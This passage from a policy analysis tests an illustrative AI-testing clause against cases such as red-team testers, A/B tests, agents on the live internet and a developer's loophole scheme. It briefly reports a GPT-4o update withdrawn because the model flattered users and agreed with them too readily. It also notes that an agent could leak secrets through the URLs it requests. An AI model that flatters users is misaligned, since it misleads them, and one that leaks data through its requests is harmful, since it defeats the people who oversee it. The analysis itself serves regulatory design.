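A legislature could combine the second wording on internal use with either cap, so that staff may rely on the model until they reach the limit. Research would not have to stop on the first day, but the cap would have to allow useful work while still being low enough to restrict internal use in practice.

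### Eight cases

The results below use the clause as printed.

| Case | Result | Is it the right result? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 paid outside attack testers | A test, but 100 of them must stop after 30 days | No |
| A free preview for a million users | Deployment | Yes |
| A paid pilot at one bank | Deployment | Yes, but a free pilot could pass |
| Weights published "for research" | Deployment | Disputed |
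| Staff using the model for daily coding | Not deployment | Disputed |
| A silent comparison test in an approved product | Deployment if the users pay for the product, otherwise a test within the limits | No |
| Early access for a government agency | A test within the limits if the agency only evaluates | No |
| An agent tested on the live internet | A test only if the regulator agrees to anything that counts as "acting on" outside systems | Left to judgement |

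**Paid attack testers.** The developer pays these 200 people, which paragraph 4 allows. But only 100 can have the experts' places, so the rest count towards the 5,000 and must leave after 30 days. Those 30 days also use up the period for ordinary volunteers, who must join at the same time or wait until the following year. This is a bad result, since the 101st attacker may find the worst fault. Raising the limit on experts to 500 would help, but a developer could then pay 300 customers a dollar each and call them experts. The clause would also need to stop experts from using the output in their own businesses.

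A preview with a million free users becomes deployment when it exceeds the cap on users, whether or not anybody pays or fills in a feedback form. An excellent research plan would not change that. If the developer needs a million people to find a rare fault, it has to ask the regulator to raise the cap or approve the model.

**The bank.** Suppose the bank pays $50,000 for 40 employees to use the model for 30 days. The pilot stays within the limits on people and time, but the fee makes it deployment. Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants companies to prove they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. One bank is hardly wide use, so a law with those words might allow the pilot.

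The clause is weak because the developer can drop the fee and let the same 40 people do the same work. This is a good test if they use the model on copies of old loan files. If they use it on current applications, officials have to decide whether the model "acts on" an applicant when a loan officer reads its summary and then decides. The safer reading is that it does, because the applicant could be denied a loan over a bad summary.

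**Published weights.** If a developer published a model's weights, downloads would soon exceed the cap on users, and the developer couldn't keep the model on computers it controls. The second wording for weights might allow publication, but officials would have to compare the model with those already public, including what each could do after people retrained it.

Retraining by other people raises another problem. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), a Senate bill, counts anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes" a covered model as its developer. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. If an approval law used that definition, a student who fine-tuned the published weights might need permission before sharing her version, even though the company that published them had called its own release research.

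**Daily coding.** The printed clause lets 2,000 engineers use the model every day for a year. The reliance wording counts the model as deployed the first time the company keeps one of its repairs to live software. A cap of 10^23 operations would let the engineers in the earlier example work for five days. A legislature's choice among these results depends on how much risk it thinks internal use creates, which no definition of "testing" can settle.

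**A government agency.** CAISI's evaluators are outside the company and the developer doesn't engage them, so they count toward the clause's 5,000. A 30-day government evaluation would fit within the clause, but it would use up the year's allowance for ordinary testers. Paragraph 7 also requires the developer to state who will take part, which is difficult if they work for the National Security Agency. The clause needs a separate exemption for official evaluators.

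Use in an agency's own work is different, because paragraph 6 requires the regulator's agreement if, for example, an intelligence agency wants to break into foreign networks with the model. Congress may not want the Commerce Department to make decisions about spying. The July FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Copying that phrase into the testing clause would go too far, because a developer could then supply a federal agency with an unapproved model to decide people's benefit claims.

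The clause also has no separate category for the "trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409, so they would count as ordinary outsiders. A project described in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would add independent assessment and published criteria for choosing those partners. With published criteria, a legislature could write a separate permission for partners without leaving their selection to a private conversation.

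**The live internet.** Suppose a developer asks an agent to find the cheapest flight to Denver. Visiting an airline's website sends requests to the airline's computers, so on a strict reading of the definition, every web search needs the regulator's agreement. On a loose reading, the agent could also open accounts and send messages to strangers without that agreement.

A drafter could allow agents to read public pages and require permission before they log in, buy something, send a message or change anything. An agent that only reads pages can still leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it requests, so the developer would have to check outgoing requests as well as limit the agent's tools. Until officials publish examples of what "act on" means, the clause leaves this case to judgement.

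### Comparison tests inside an approved product

In a comparison test, often called an A/B test, the developer's software randomly divides a product's users into two groups. One keeps the old model and the other gets the new one, under the same name and behind the same button. The developer then compares how often people in each group approve of the answers, complain or come back the next day. Nobody has to know about the test. If a product has 100 million users, a test on 1 per cent of them reaches a million people.

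The July FRONTIER Act would probably allow this comparison with any number of users. The bill doesn't count access mainly for evaluation as deployment, and the developer assigns people to the new version to evaluate it. Opponents could reply that the users came to get their work done, but they would have gone to the same website without the test. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill would require developers to publish information when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, so that duty wouldn't apply if the comparison isn't deployment.

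Under the illustrative clause, the result depends on whether the users pay. A subscriber who gets the new model has paid for it through the price of an approved product, so paragraph 4 counts a test on even 50 subscribers as deployment. A test on 5,000 people who use the free version can run for 30 days. This difference is hard to defend, because the risk is the same for both groups and the rule would encourage developers to try unfinished models only on people who don't pay.

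The cap would also limit what the developer can learn. Suppose people approve of half the old model's answers, each person rates one answer, and the group on the old model is very large. The standard sample-size formula then gives the number of people needed on the new model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the share of answers approved, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. That number is roughly two divided by the square of the change.

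| People who get the new model | Smallest change in approval the test can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 percentage points |
| 20,000 | 1 percentage point |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 percentage points |

With 5,000 people, a developer would notice if its model had become clearly worse, but could easily miss the small improvements that product teams look for. That seems a reasonable limit on an unapproved model. Rare dangers need a different calculation, based on the number of requests.

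User approval is also a poor measure of safety. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later said that its comparison tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. A developer shouldn't be able to justify a large comparison as safety research if it measures only whether people like the answers.

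The clause's worst flaw in this case is that it allows the test on free users without telling them. It requires notice only to the regulator. A drafter could borrow from drug trials, where patients agree to take part without knowing which treatment they will get. Users could agree in advance to receive test versions for a month, with a simple way to leave. The law could then allow comparisons on both paying and free users, within the same cap.

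The law must also specify which changes create an unapproved model. The FRONTIER text defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed", such as a new feature. A model retrained to behave differently behind the same interface fits that definition poorly, although officials would have to write detailed criteria within 180 days. Requiring new approval for every retraining could delay a small repair by months, but requiring it for none could let a developer replace the approved model piece by piece. The clause covers modified versions of an unapproved model, but the rest of the law has to define how far an approval extends.

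### A developer's best attempt

Suppose a company has an unapproved model that is excellent at legal work, and wants to win the market before its rivals. Its lawyers design a test that closely follows the clause.

A company invites 5,000 people who choose software for large law firms to use its model free for 30 days, and gives them accurate notice. The research plan is to find out how often the model invents a court case, and the company bases the sample size on the error rate it wants to measure. The testers check the answers against closed files. On the last day, the company closes every account and sends the regulator a proper report.

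The clause doesn't catch any of this. Paragraph 3 makes the company explain how many people it needs, but not why it picked these people. Requiring it to choose testers at random, as suggested earlier, would fix most of the problem. Even so, the company would have done some real research, and the buyers would have had only a month with the model.

The day after the test, the company opens a legal research service. Law firms send it questions, its staff put them to the unapproved model, and the firms pay for a finished memo. No firm has an account. The company's lawyers argue that it is selling its employees' work and that the model is only a tool they use.

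The argument should fail if the staff only copy questions in and answers out, because the firms are then sending requests to the model through a person instead of a website, and the company is charging them for it. The regulator can also rely on paragraph 8 if the customers are the former testers, because the two arrangements give them a continuing service, though the regulator has to prove this.

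If the staff check the sources and rewrite the memos for new customers, the printed clause probably doesn't catch the service, because no outsider has access and the clause doesn't limit internal use. The reliance wording would catch the service from its first memo, because the company keeps and sells the output.

A compute cap might not stop a service used by thousands of firms. Suppose 5,000 firms each send 20 questions a day, and the model uses 10,000 tokens on each question. With the model from the earlier examples, which uses 2 × 10^11 operations per token, the service would use 2 × 10^20 operations a day and could run for 500 days under a cap of 10^23. If each question instead needed a long investigation of a million tokens, the service would reach the cap in five days, even with the same number of firms and questions.
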